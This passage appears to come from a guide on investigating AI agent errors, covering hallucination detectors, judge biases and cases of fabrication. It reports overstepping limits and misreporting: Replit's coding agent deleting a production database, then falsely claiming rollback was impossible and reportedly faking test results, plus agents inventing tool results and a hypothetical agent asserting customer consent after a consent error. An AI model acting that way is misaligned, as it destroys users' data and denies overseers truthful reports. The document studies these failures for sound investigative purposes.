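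*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measures how many faithful answers similarity-based detectors wrongly flag when their thresholds are set to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers. A score that combined embeddings, an entailment classifier and word overlap flagged 88% of the faithful answers in a sample from RAGTruth. The same score flagged no faithful answers on a test set where each wrong answer was taken from a different question on the same broad topic. Those wrong answers were far from the source in meaning and easy to spot, while the errors that models actually make tend to stay close to it.

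GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on another dataset called HaluEval, flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught 67% of hallucinated ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of faithful answers if set to catch the same share of hallucinations. His paper, a single-author preprint, describes the errors in HaluEval as real, but Chen and colleagues point out that the dataset's makers prompted a model to produce wrong answers.

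Prompted errors can make detectors look much better than they are. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one model as a detector and got an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval. On two sets of naturally occurring errors, the same method scored 0.67 and 0.66.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to an agent's records, covering source code and the output of developer tools as well as documents. General-purpose judges did badly on the code. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra found 59% of the unsupported text, but only 13% of what it flagged was unsupported. These judges mostly objected to correct new code because it didn't appear in the source, even though the request was to write it. Anyone who checks an agent's drafts or plans could make the same mistake. New text needs checking against the request, and only the facts it relies on need a source.

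A small model that Kovács and colleagues trained for the task did much better, but its training data contained the same kind of artificial errors as the test. The table shows some of these results alongside those for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Chen and colleagues used as the judge on TRIVIA+, their own collection of answers based on retrieved documents.

| Detector | Material | What the test counts | Unsupported content caught | Flags that were right |
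|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained by Kovács and colleagues | Tool output | Characters | 70% | 74% |
| Detector trained by Kovács and colleagues | Code | Characters | 61% | 60% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra as judge | Code | Characters | 59% | 13% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Code | Whole answers | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | Retrieved documents (TRIVIA+) | Whole answers | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | RAGTruth questions | Whole answers | 86% | 48% |

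MiniCheck's perfect recall in the code test doesn't show that it can tell correct answers from wrong ones. About half the answers contained an error, and a detector that flagged every answer would get exactly the same score.

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods on six kinds of task and found that trained detectors generalize poorly to new data. The detector built on RAGTruth's training data scored an F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.323 on summaries from another collection. Another detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, flagged far too much text where errors were rare. GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt was the most consistent across tasks, with an average F1 of 0.69 for identifying faulty sentences and 0.50 for identifying the exact words. Letting the model reason before answering improved results for every model they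 tried. A company that buys a detector based on one benchmark should therefore test it on a sample of its own traces.

Detectors also do worse on longer contexts. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is roughly 1,250 tokens, a small fraction of what an agent may have in its context after fifty steps. None of these benchmarks measures how well a detector would do at that length.

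The labels used as correct answers contain errors. In a check after training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were correct about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two of them agreed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined cases from two older summary benchmarks where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the label. The reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one benchmark and 55 of 63 from the other. However, the reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could read the models' reasons before deciding, which probably biased them towards the models. Even so, some of the measured error comes from wrong labels, so judges may be better than their scores suggest. The judges in these tests were also mostly small, open-weight or older models, so the best current ones may do better still.

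### Biases of language-model judges

A judge that checks support has to set aside what it believes about the world. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They asked thirteen models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whatever matched the new reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after the swap, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The models were grading answers, so the test doesn't directly measure how well they check support. But a judge with GPT-4o's weakness could easily mark a false claim as unsupported even though the agent's file supports it, and the investigator would then look for a fault in the agent instead of the file.

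Judges can also be lenient with text from their own model. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a study of question answering over databases of linked facts, reports that DeepSeek-V3 rated 33.7% of the additions made with DeepSeek-V3 as strictly faithful, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.1% of them. Part of the gap could come from Qwen being stricter or less able, but Qwen was also lenient towards its own output. The judge should come from a different company than the model the agent under investigation runs on.

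Hints about the expected answer can mislead a judge even when it can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges with access to a database that an agent had migrated. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge, which had been given a false warning supposedly from an expert, scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. This is one illustrated case, but an investigation is full of such warnings. A prompt that begins "this agent sent money to the wrong account" encourages the judge to find something wrong. It's safer to mix the disputed claim with a dozen ordinary ones and leave the harm out of the prompt.

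### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 2% of an agent's claims are unsupported, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that it flags 80% of unsupported claims and correctly leaves 95% of supported ones alone. These numbers are invented, but the detector would be better than most of those described above. Out of 10,000 claims:

- 200 are unsupported, and the detector flags 160 of them;
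- 9,800 are supported, and the detector flags 5% of them, which is 490.

It raises 650 alarms, and 160 of them are right, or about 25%. In general, if $p$ is the share of claims that are unsupported, $a$ the sensitivity and $b$ the specificity, then

$$P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)}$$

Most alarms are false because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones, so even a low rate of false alarms on them adds up. If half the claims were unsupported, the same detector would be right in 94% of its alarms. The unsupported share varies widely in practice. Huang and Lane found that unsupported words made up 3% of the text in one set of summaries and 47% in another. Precision measured on one set therefore can't be carried over to another, even if the detector's error rates are the same on both.

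The Claude judge's published scores on TRIVIA+ imply a specificity of about 71%. If it performed the same way on single claims, and 2% of those claims were unsupported, only about 5% of the claims it flagged would be unsupported.

An investigation into a known harm starts from a different position. The payment has gone to the wrong account, and the investigator wants to know about one claim, the account number that the agent submitted. A claim that the harm points to is much more likely to be unsupported than one picked at random. It isn't certain to be, because the agent may have copied a wrong number faithfully from a wrong document. Suppose the investigator knows from earlier cases that such a claim is unsupported 40% of the time. With the same detector, an alarm now raises the probability to 91%:

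$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6} \approx 0.91$$

If the detector does not flag the claim, the probability falls to about 12%, which is still six times the rate among ordinary claims and far too high to clear the agent. Both results depend heavily on the 40% figure, so the investigator should say where it came from and check whether the conclusion still holds with a lower and a higher figure.

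If the investigator picked out this claim because the detector had flagged it, running the same detector again adds almost nothing, because that flag has already been counted as evidence. A different detector adds less than you would expect from its error rates if it tends to fail on the same claims. For a claim this important, two people should read the context independently and write down the passage they rely on. The detector is most useful for the other several hundred claims, where its flags can help the investigator decide what to read first.

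### Support from several passages

Suppose an agent writes that a payment is due on 1 July. The invoice in its context is dated 1 June, and a contract gives the customer 30 days to pay. Only the two documents together support the date. AIS allows for this by testing a claim against a set of passages. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the same edition.

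The investigator should record all the passages, the calculation and any assumption that connects them. In the payment example, the assumption is that the contract covers this invoice. If the contract covers a different service, the claim has no support even though the arithmetic is correct.

Many detectors would miss a claim that needs two documents to support it. The entailment score that Sinha tested compares each sentence of an answer with one document at a time and keeps the best result. LMLineage picks a single main document for each sentence. Such a claim can therefore score poorly with both methods. When a detector finds no support, the investigator should look for a combination of passages that could have produced the claim before accepting that result.

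### Sources that conflict

If the refund dispute on 4471 is listed as open in the accounts file but as settled in an email in the same context, the claim "the dispute was settled" is both supported and contradicted, and a single label would leave out one of these findings. The AIS wording helps because it names the source, as in "according to the email, the dispute was settled" and "according to the file, the dispute was not settled". The investigator should record both statements, with the dates of both documents.

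The company may need to ask the customer which document was correct, but the agent's instructions determine which one it should have followed. If the system prompt gave the accounts file priority, the agent used the wrong source, even though its claim had support.

An automatic detector is unlikely to make these distinctions unless told to. Kovács and colleagues' published detector prompt defines a contradiction as a conflict with the context, but has no rule for a context that conflicts with itself. The simplest remedy is to run the check once per document and compare the answers.

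### Tables and images

A table cell means little without its headings. A row that reads "4471 | 3 March | Y" supports the claim that the account is on hold if the third column is headed "Hold", but the claim that it can be deleted if the heading is "Cleared for deletion". Rashkin and colleagues gave annotators the title and surrounding text along with the cells when they tested descriptions of tables. An investigator needs the table as the model received it, because software that converts a spreadsheet to text may drop the headings or push a value into the next column. A claim that looks wrong beside the original spreadsheet may follow exactly from the damaged text.

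Detectors trained on prose can struggle when the source is a structured record. On such records, only 25% of the sentences that AlignScore flagged were faulty, and it found only 43% of the faulty ones. Huang and Lane suggest that its training data probably included no such records. To check a single value, a short program that looks up the row and column is more reliable than any of these detectors.

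When a source is an image, the investigator needs to know whether the program passed the model the picture itself or only the text that recognition software extracted from it. Suppose the scan of an invoice shows account 20417738 and the software read the last digit as 3. A model that received only the text and paid 20417733 copied its context correctly. If the model received the picture, the investigator has to view it at the resolution the model received, because a program may have shrunk it until the digits blurred. A text search doesn't cover the contents of images, so "not found" is a provisional label until someone has examined every image in the context.

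## Fabrication: content that no source accounts for

The matching procedure found no source passage for the claim that the customer had agreed to the deletion of account 4471. That claim is a fabrication only if the model also could not have produced it by altering something in the delivered context. Another claim, "The refund dispute was settled", does not meet this second condition, because it reads like an altered version of the file's sentence about the dispute.

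With enough changes any text can become any other, so there must be a limit on what counts as altering a source. A workable rule is that a claim can be an altered version of a passage only if both concern the same fact or contain the same value. If the file lists the refund as £80 and the report gives £310, the report distorts the figure. If the file gives no amount for this refund but lists £310 beside another account, the agent probably attached a real figure to the wrong customer, which is also a distortion. If the context contains neither an amount for the refund nor the figure £310, the agent fabricated the amount.

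This rule classifies texts and can't show how the model arrived at them. A model that didn't use the file's sentence might have written "settled" anyway. The distinction still matters when choosing a repair. Adding more documents is unlikely to help when an output distorts a passage, because the model already had the right information, but it may help with a fabrication if the model lacked the information it needed.

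### What "hallucination" means

Researchers usually call fabrication "hallucination", a word that can also mean any wrong answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent run as hallucinated whenever its final answer differs from the correct one. Its categories include arithmetic mistakes, missing tool calls and wrong information that came from the user. An agent that copied a customer's mistyped date would count as hallucinating, even though the date is in its context.

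*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it observes. A deletion that broke a standing instruction would qualify even if everything the agent wrote was true. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has a category for agents that call the right tool and then misinterpret, omit or distort its result, so the category also covers suppression.

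Hallucinations are also commonly divided into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Another common distinction is between faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's input, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. The table applies these terms to four statements about account 4471. In this example, the account really closed on 13 March, the dispute is still open, and the customer never agreed to anything. The payments system shows an £80 refund, but the model never received that record.

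| Statement | Faithful? | Factual? | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed 3 March" (the file gives the same date) | Yes | No | Neither | Faithful transformation of a wrong source |
| "The refund dispute was settled" | No | No | Intrinsic | Distorting transformation |
| "The customer agreed to the deletion" | No | No | Extrinsic | Fabrication |
| "The disputed refund was £80" | No | Yes | Extrinsic | Fabrication that happens to be true |

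Many benchmarks count both contradictions and additions as hallucinations, so a published hallucination rate will usually be higher than the rate of fabrication. Separating the two is useful in an investigation because they require different evidence. An investigator can show a contradiction by putting the output next to the source passage it conflicts with, where anyone can check it, but to show a fabrication they have to establish that no source passage accounts for the output.

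### Showing that no source exists

To show that no source exists, the investigator has to search the whole context delivered to the model, not only the retrieved documents. Tool definitions, for instance, often contain sample values, such as `account_id: "12345"`, which a model may copy into a real call.

Investigators can easily overlook error messages when looking for the source of a claim. Suppose the deletion tool had first replied "Error: customer consent required", and the model had then resent the call with the consent field set to "yes". The error doesn't support the claim that the customer agreed, but the model could have turned the requirement for consent into a report of it. The finding would then change from fabrication to distorting transformation. The company would also learn that its tool accepts the agent's claim of consent without checking it.

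The search has an end, because the delivered context is a finite text. A context of 100,000 tokens holds roughly 75,000 English words, which a person could read in about five hours. That is reasonable for one claim behind a serious harm. A finding of fabrication might read like this:

> The logged request at step 6 is 41,200 tokens long, which matches the provider's count. Two readers went through all of it, including the tool definitions and error messages, and found no passage that supports "the customer agreed to the deletion" or concerns the customer's agreement. The finding is therefore fabrication.

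If part of the context is missing, the finding is "unresolved", because the missing part could contain the source. "Unresolved" doesn't clear the agent. The company may still decide to block deletions without written consent, but it shouldn't record that the model invented the consent.

### Cases that look alike

A model may state something it learned in training. An agent handling a refund for a Danish customer might write that Denmark uses the krone, which no document in its context mentions. This statement fits the literal definition of fabrication, but counting it as one would make the real findings harder to see. The investigator should label it outside knowledge if a reliable source confirms it and the model could plausibly have learned it in training. One test is to ask the same model the question several times in a fresh session, without the company's documents. If it keeps giving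 the same correct answer, training is the likely source. Training rarely explains private facts. A model is very unlikely to have learned the £80 refund that way, so a correct figure suggests either a gap in the log or a lucky guess.

A model may also guess a value because a tool requires one. If a refund tool requires a reason code and nobody has given the agent one, the model may fill the field with "customer request". The investigator should compare the call as the model wrote it with the tool definition and with the arguments the program passed on. If the code appears only in the passed arguments, the program added it. If the definition names "customer request" as the default, the model had a source. If neither is true and nothing else in the context accounts for the value, it is a fabrication, and the company should change the tool so that it accepts "unknown".

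Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, counted 322 cases across ten models in which an agent called a tool that didn't exist or passed arguments that no tool declared. Invented tools were more common when the model wrote its calls as free-form JSON, a text format for structured data. A program can catch most such calls by checking them against its list of tools and their fields. But Iyer also describes borrowed arguments that pass this check, so a correctly formatted call may still contain a guess.

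More serious harm can follow when a model invents a tool's result or reports an action it never took, because later steps may treat the report as evidence. As with an agent's diary of its steps, the investigator checks the report against the program's own trace and the outside system's log. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this by giving an agent either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to say that the right tool is missing, but a model may instead invent a tool and its result, such as a clock function and the time it supposedly returned.

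A fabrication can also come from an earlier run. Suppose the agent had invented the customer's agreement in April and the program had saved it to memory. In May, that memory entry is part of the delivered context, so an agent that repeats it is faithful to its source. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* warns that one false entry can become "ground truth" for every agent that reads it afterwards. To test for this, the investigator finds the run that created the entry and compares the entry with that run's context. In this example, the investigator would report both the fabrication in April and the faithful repetition in May.

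That comparison requires the company to keep the history of the agent's memory. Software may merge or rewrite entries, so the text the May run received can differ from what the April run saved. AWS says its own memory product marks outdated entries invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves that history. The AWS guidance promotes this product and gives no measurements of how often fabrications spread this way.

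### How often agents present values they never received

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model writes when its tool returns nothing usable. They prepared 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. Because the data were fictional, the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. It had to call a tool, and every attempt returned the same unusable reply. A second model then compared each response with the tool's reply.

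The main analysis covers 688 requests for which the tool's description included the requested value. When the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on what the tool returned, 13.95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses presented a value without warning that it might be wrong. The figure was 8.43% without that instruction and 24.63% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though the CrewAI test used a somewhat different procedure.

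The results depended heavily on how the tool failed. The table shows the share of responses that were false, including a few refusals that gave a false reason.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | False responses with the instruction | False responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Garbled characters | Success | 23.3% | 16.3% |
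| Outdated or unavailable data | Success | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A reply without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A reply cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error | Error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabrication whether it invents a balance of $4,182.30 or repeats the garbled characters as the balance. Under the narrower definition, repeating the characters is copying bad input, because they have a source. Reading missing data as zero would be a distorting transformation. Redaction and garbling, the two failures that leave something to copy in the value's place, account for 59 of the 97 false responses given with the instruction. If any of those 59 responses copied the reply, the true rate of invention is lower than 13.95%, but the combined figure doesn't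 show by how much.

An added instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering cut the model's false responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Investigators can also use the line as evidence by searching a trace for answers that lack it. In the tests, nearly half of the responses that omitted the line contained a fabrication.

These percentages describe cases in which the tool had already failed, so they don't show how often an agent fabricates in ordinary use. The judge also came from the same model family as the model under test, and only one person checked its labels, on a sample of 30. The gap in rates between failures the tool reported and failures it didn't is large enough to remain despite a fair amount of labelling error, but the exact rates are less certain.

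Models are poor at finding where a fabrication began in a run. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to read 693 agent runs, averaging 7.6 steps, and name the step responsible for any wrong answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. For errors in tool use, five commercial models averaged 11.6%, little better than the 7.2% for random choice. The researchers had removed runs on which four models agreed, so the remaining cases were unusually hard. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in 78% of cases. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but an investigator should still check a model's choice of step.

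### Polluted context in a working system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows one personal assistant in daily use. The assistant was connected to WhatsApp and Discord and had about 40 scheduled jobs that gathered material, summarised it and sent the results to its owner. Wu built and ran it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the assistant itself used other models. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, faults that continued while every automated check reported that the system was healthy.

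Wu sorts the failures by how they escaped notice. One came from a quirk of the operating system, and four from wrong assumptions in the design. In five, a layer of software hid the error or removed the details that explained it. Eight came from a missed setup step or a misleading diagnostic tool, and the remaining four were fabrications.

In the first fabrication, a malformed character in scraped text broke a request to a model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error to the channel meant for results, so the program stored it as the model's findings. Another model call, asked to find themes in the stored material, produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the owner as a routine digest. Wu credits the repair mainly to one code change, which sent log messages to the error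 channel instead.

The second case began when the program saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked about something else, and the model told him to change a security setting on his computer. In another case, the model had received a list of research papers related to the owner's project. It announced the public release of a version that existed only in the project's internal change log and invented a source for the news.

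In the fourth case, a model call failed, and an ordinary script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. Wu attributes all four incidents to polluted context, meaning material such as error logs or stale alerts placed where the model's input should contain useful information. That description fits the three outputs that a model wrote, but not the weekly review, because the script produced its false content.

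Wu argues that the models behaved as trained and that the fault lay in what the system had delivered to them. Others treat hallucination as a weakness in how the model generates text, to be reduced by better training. The experiment by Sethi and colleagues supports both views. False responses almost disappeared when the tool reported its own failure, so the system around the model matters a great deal. The model also matters. Even with redacted values, the worst case in their table, it responded honestly more than half the time, and smaller models fabricated more often on the same requests.

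Wu's study can't show how much each side contributes, partly because of how it selected cases. If a model had received the server error and replied "the input contains only error messages", the owner would have noticed the fault and the incident wouldn't have counted as silent, so such successes are missing from the 22 cases. Three cases are also very few. If polluted context lay behind only 70% of fabrications, all three cases would still involve it about a third of the time. The people who ran the system also classified its failures, without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision.

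The study is still a good reason to inspect the input before blaming the model. In all three cases a reader could find the stray material in the context, and a company can remove it without waiting for a better model. The outputs may not all be fabrications in the strict sense. For example, if the stored material about Hugging Face mentioned an outage, the "crisis" could be a distortion of that passage.

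In another of Wu's incidents, a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools from looking, so they returned empty results, which the operators read as normal. An investigator searching a log for the source of a claim could also be misled by a search that isn't working, so it helps to search first for a phrase known to be in the log. Automated checks caught few of the failures in this study. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output and noticing something odd.

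### The Replit database deletion

The best-known case of an agent misreporting its own actions involves Replit's AI coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app when it deleted his production database, which held live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

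According to SaaStr, the agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. But the data was recovered, manually by Lemkin according to Fortune, or by Replit according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

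The claim about the rollback was therefore false, and Masad's explanation makes fabrication plausible, since the agent seems to have had no document to consult. However, the published accounts quote the agent's messages but not the full text it received. A failed command or an error message could have suggested that no backup existed, so the finding is "unresolved".

Other parts of the story depend on Lemkin's account. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) attributes to him the claims that the agent created 4,000 fictional users, gave false results for software tests and ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. TechTarget says the agent's confession came from "what appeared to be screenshots" of his chat. The confession is also model output, so it can't confirm what the agent did or why.

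An investigator with the logs could check most of these claims. Developers often ask for dummy users, so the 4,000 records would be a fabrication only if nobody had requested them or if the agent had presented them as real. The testing software's log would show whether the tests had run and what the results were. The agent's statement that every version of the database was gone was even easier to check, because someone could have tried the rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's report about the deletion.

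## Transformation: source content that was changed

An agent can transform source content by summarising a file or by copying a date from an invoice into a tool call. The result is faithful if the source still supports it and distorting otherwise. To tell which, the investigator has to trace how the agent got from the source passage to the claim.

### Testing a transformation

The investigator identifies the source passage, writes down the change that turned it into the claim, and checks whether the source also supports the claim. If it does, the change was justified.

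Suppose a supplier's statement lists invoices for £400, £350 and £250 and a credit note for £150, and the agent pays £1,150. Adding all four amounts gives exactly that figure, but the statement doesn't justify adding the credit note, which reduces the debt to £850. Writing the operation down also helps investigators decide what to check next. If the software that converted the statement to text dropped the words "credit note", the text the model received did justify the addition, and the company should fix the conversion.

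Some operations need a fact from outside the passage. To convert an invoice total of $1,200 into pounds, the agent needs an exchange rate. If the system prompt gives one, the invoice and the prompt together support the result. If the context doesn't give one, the rate probably came from the model's training and may be years old.

An instruction can also tell the agent to change source content in a way the source doesn't justify. A prompt to round payments to the nearest hundred pounds would explain why the agent paid £1,200 on an invoice for £1,180, but the invoice still doesn't support the claim that £1,200 was due. The investigator should record the instruction, because the company has to change it.

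With enough numbers, some calculation will match a wrong figure by accident. Forty amounts form 780 pairs, and adding and subtracting each pair gives 1,560 results. If those results were spread evenly over 10,000 possible whole-pound amounts, an invented figure would match at least one of them about 14% of the time. A calculation is a more convincing explanation for the wrong figure if all its amounts come from one document and a person could easily make the same mistake.

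### Common operations

| Operation | Source | Faithful result | Distorting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The supplier asked us to delay payment" | "The supplier requested later payment" | "The supplier agreed to later payment" |
| Arithmetic | "£400 and £350 due, less £150 credit" | "£600 due" | "£900 due" |
| Unit or currency conversion | "5,000 pence" | "£50" | "£5,000" |
| Merging records | "J. Smith, Leeds" and "J. Smith, York" | "Two records for J. Smith" | "J. Smith has addresses in Leeds and York" |
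| Loss of a hedge | "The customer may have been refunded" | "Possibly refunded" | "The customer has been refunded" |
| Loss of a condition | "Delete only if the customer consents" | "Deletion needs the customer's consent" | "Delete this account" |
| Wider scope | "The three accounts checked have no disputes" | "No disputes on the accounts checked" | "Closed accounts have no disputes" |
| Changed tense or date | "The bank will confirm on 4 March" | "Confirmation expected 4 March" | "The bank confirmed on 4 March" |
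| Right value, wrong entity | "Acme is owed £900, Apex £400" | "Apex: £400" | "Apex: £900" |
| Outdated value preferred to its correction | "Total £900. Corrected on 5 May to £700" | "Total £700" | "Total £900" |

String matching is weakest on the last two rows because the wrong value appears in the source. When the source corrects a value, the finding depends on whether the correction reached the model. If the program had cut the text off before the correction, the model would have copied "Total £900" faithfully from an incomplete document.

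Transformation that drops a condition can resemble suppression. "Delete this account" is transformation because it distorts the source, which permits deletion only with consent. If the agent had written only "closed 3 March" and left out the sentence about consent, its statement would be true and the omission would be suppression.

### The border with fabrication

A wrong account number is altered rather than invented if some passage concerns the same fact or contains the same value. Here the fact is which account belongs to the supplier, so a passage that gives the supplier's account number can be the source of the wrong one, even if the two are worded differently. An invoice that names the supplier but gives no bank details can't be the source, because it shares only a topic with the claim.

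Suppose the supplier's real account number is 31926840 and the agent pays 31926340. The wrong number is plausible enough that a clerk might miss the error. The finding depends on where each number appears in the records.

| What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|
| The context gives 31926340 as the supplier's account | Faithful copy of a wrong source |
| The context gives 31926340 as another company's account | Distorting transformation: right value, wrong entity |
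| The context gives only 31926840, and the raw output has 31926340 | Distorting transformation: miscopied digit |
| The raw output has 31926840, but the program passed on 31926340 | Faithful output, changed by the program |
| Neither number is in the logged context | Unresolved until the investigator has ruled out a gap in the log |

In the last row, a source the investigator hasn't found is far more likely than a fabrication. Only 72 of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers differ from 31926840 in exactly one place, so a random guess would hit one of them about once in 1.4 million tries. The real number may have reached the model through a scanned image, a memory entry or an earlier turn missing from the log. If the supplier publishes its bank details, the model could also have learned the number in training.

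A completely different number, such as 90457216, is harder to classify. If the supplier's real account number was in the context, the output still misstates a fact the model had received, so the finding is distortion. The investigator should add that nothing in the context explains the digits, because otherwise the company may spend time looking for a copying fault.

Whether a payment tool catches such a mistake depends partly on the number's format. International account numbers (IBANs) include check digits that expose any single wrong digit, so a tool that validates them will refuse the transfer. A tool that accepts plain account numbers without a check may let the transfer through.

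### Altered facts and quotations in news answers

Many of these operations appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were graded by 271 journalists, who didn't know which assistant had written each one. Of 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. The most common issue was poor sourcing, such as citing a page that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Twenty percent had a significant accuracy problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader.

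Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the cited article named the minister. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer considered this unfair to the police.

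Some of the altered quotations are close to fabrication. The leader of a British union had said that its members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity quoted this as "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". Without quotation marks this would be a fair paraphrase, but readers expect quoted words to be exact. The same answer quoted a city council spokesperson, and the study calls that quotation fabricated because the BBC couldn't find it anywhere. However, the journalists didn't have the text that Perplexity had received. If it included a council statement about support for affected staff, the quotation would be altered rather than fabricated. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

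None of these percentages is a rate of distortion. The accuracy figure combines altered facts with invented ones and with facts copied correctly from old articles. The assistants also run on newer models now. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart, but the questions and some of the product versions also changed.

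Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, repeated the study and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the results as close to those from other countries. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

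### Overstated research findings

Scientific papers are useful for studying distortion because researchers usually choose hedges and limits with care. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes: a finding about the people studied became a statement about a whole category, the past tense became the present, or a description became a recommendation. Two specialists coded the texts. A third, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed.

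In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share was among the summaries, for the newer models tested with all three prompts. The second prompt included an instruction to work step by step, and the third included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

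| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with that prompt. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the full articles, the odds of such a conclusion were nearly five times those for summaries that medical experts wrote for a professional journal. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might exaggerate more than those experts.

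These figures don't measure how often the summaries were false. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion, and they counted changing "did not result in" to "does not" the same way as omitting the dose used in a drug trial. They tested the newest models in March 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The three changes are still worth checking for in an agent's notes, because "the backup failed on Monday" and "the backup fails" can lead to quite different actions.

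Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five later models to rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or for a lay audience. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5.4-nano changed the level of certainty in 30% of its rewrites, the lowest share, and LLaMA 3.3 in 49%, the highest. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

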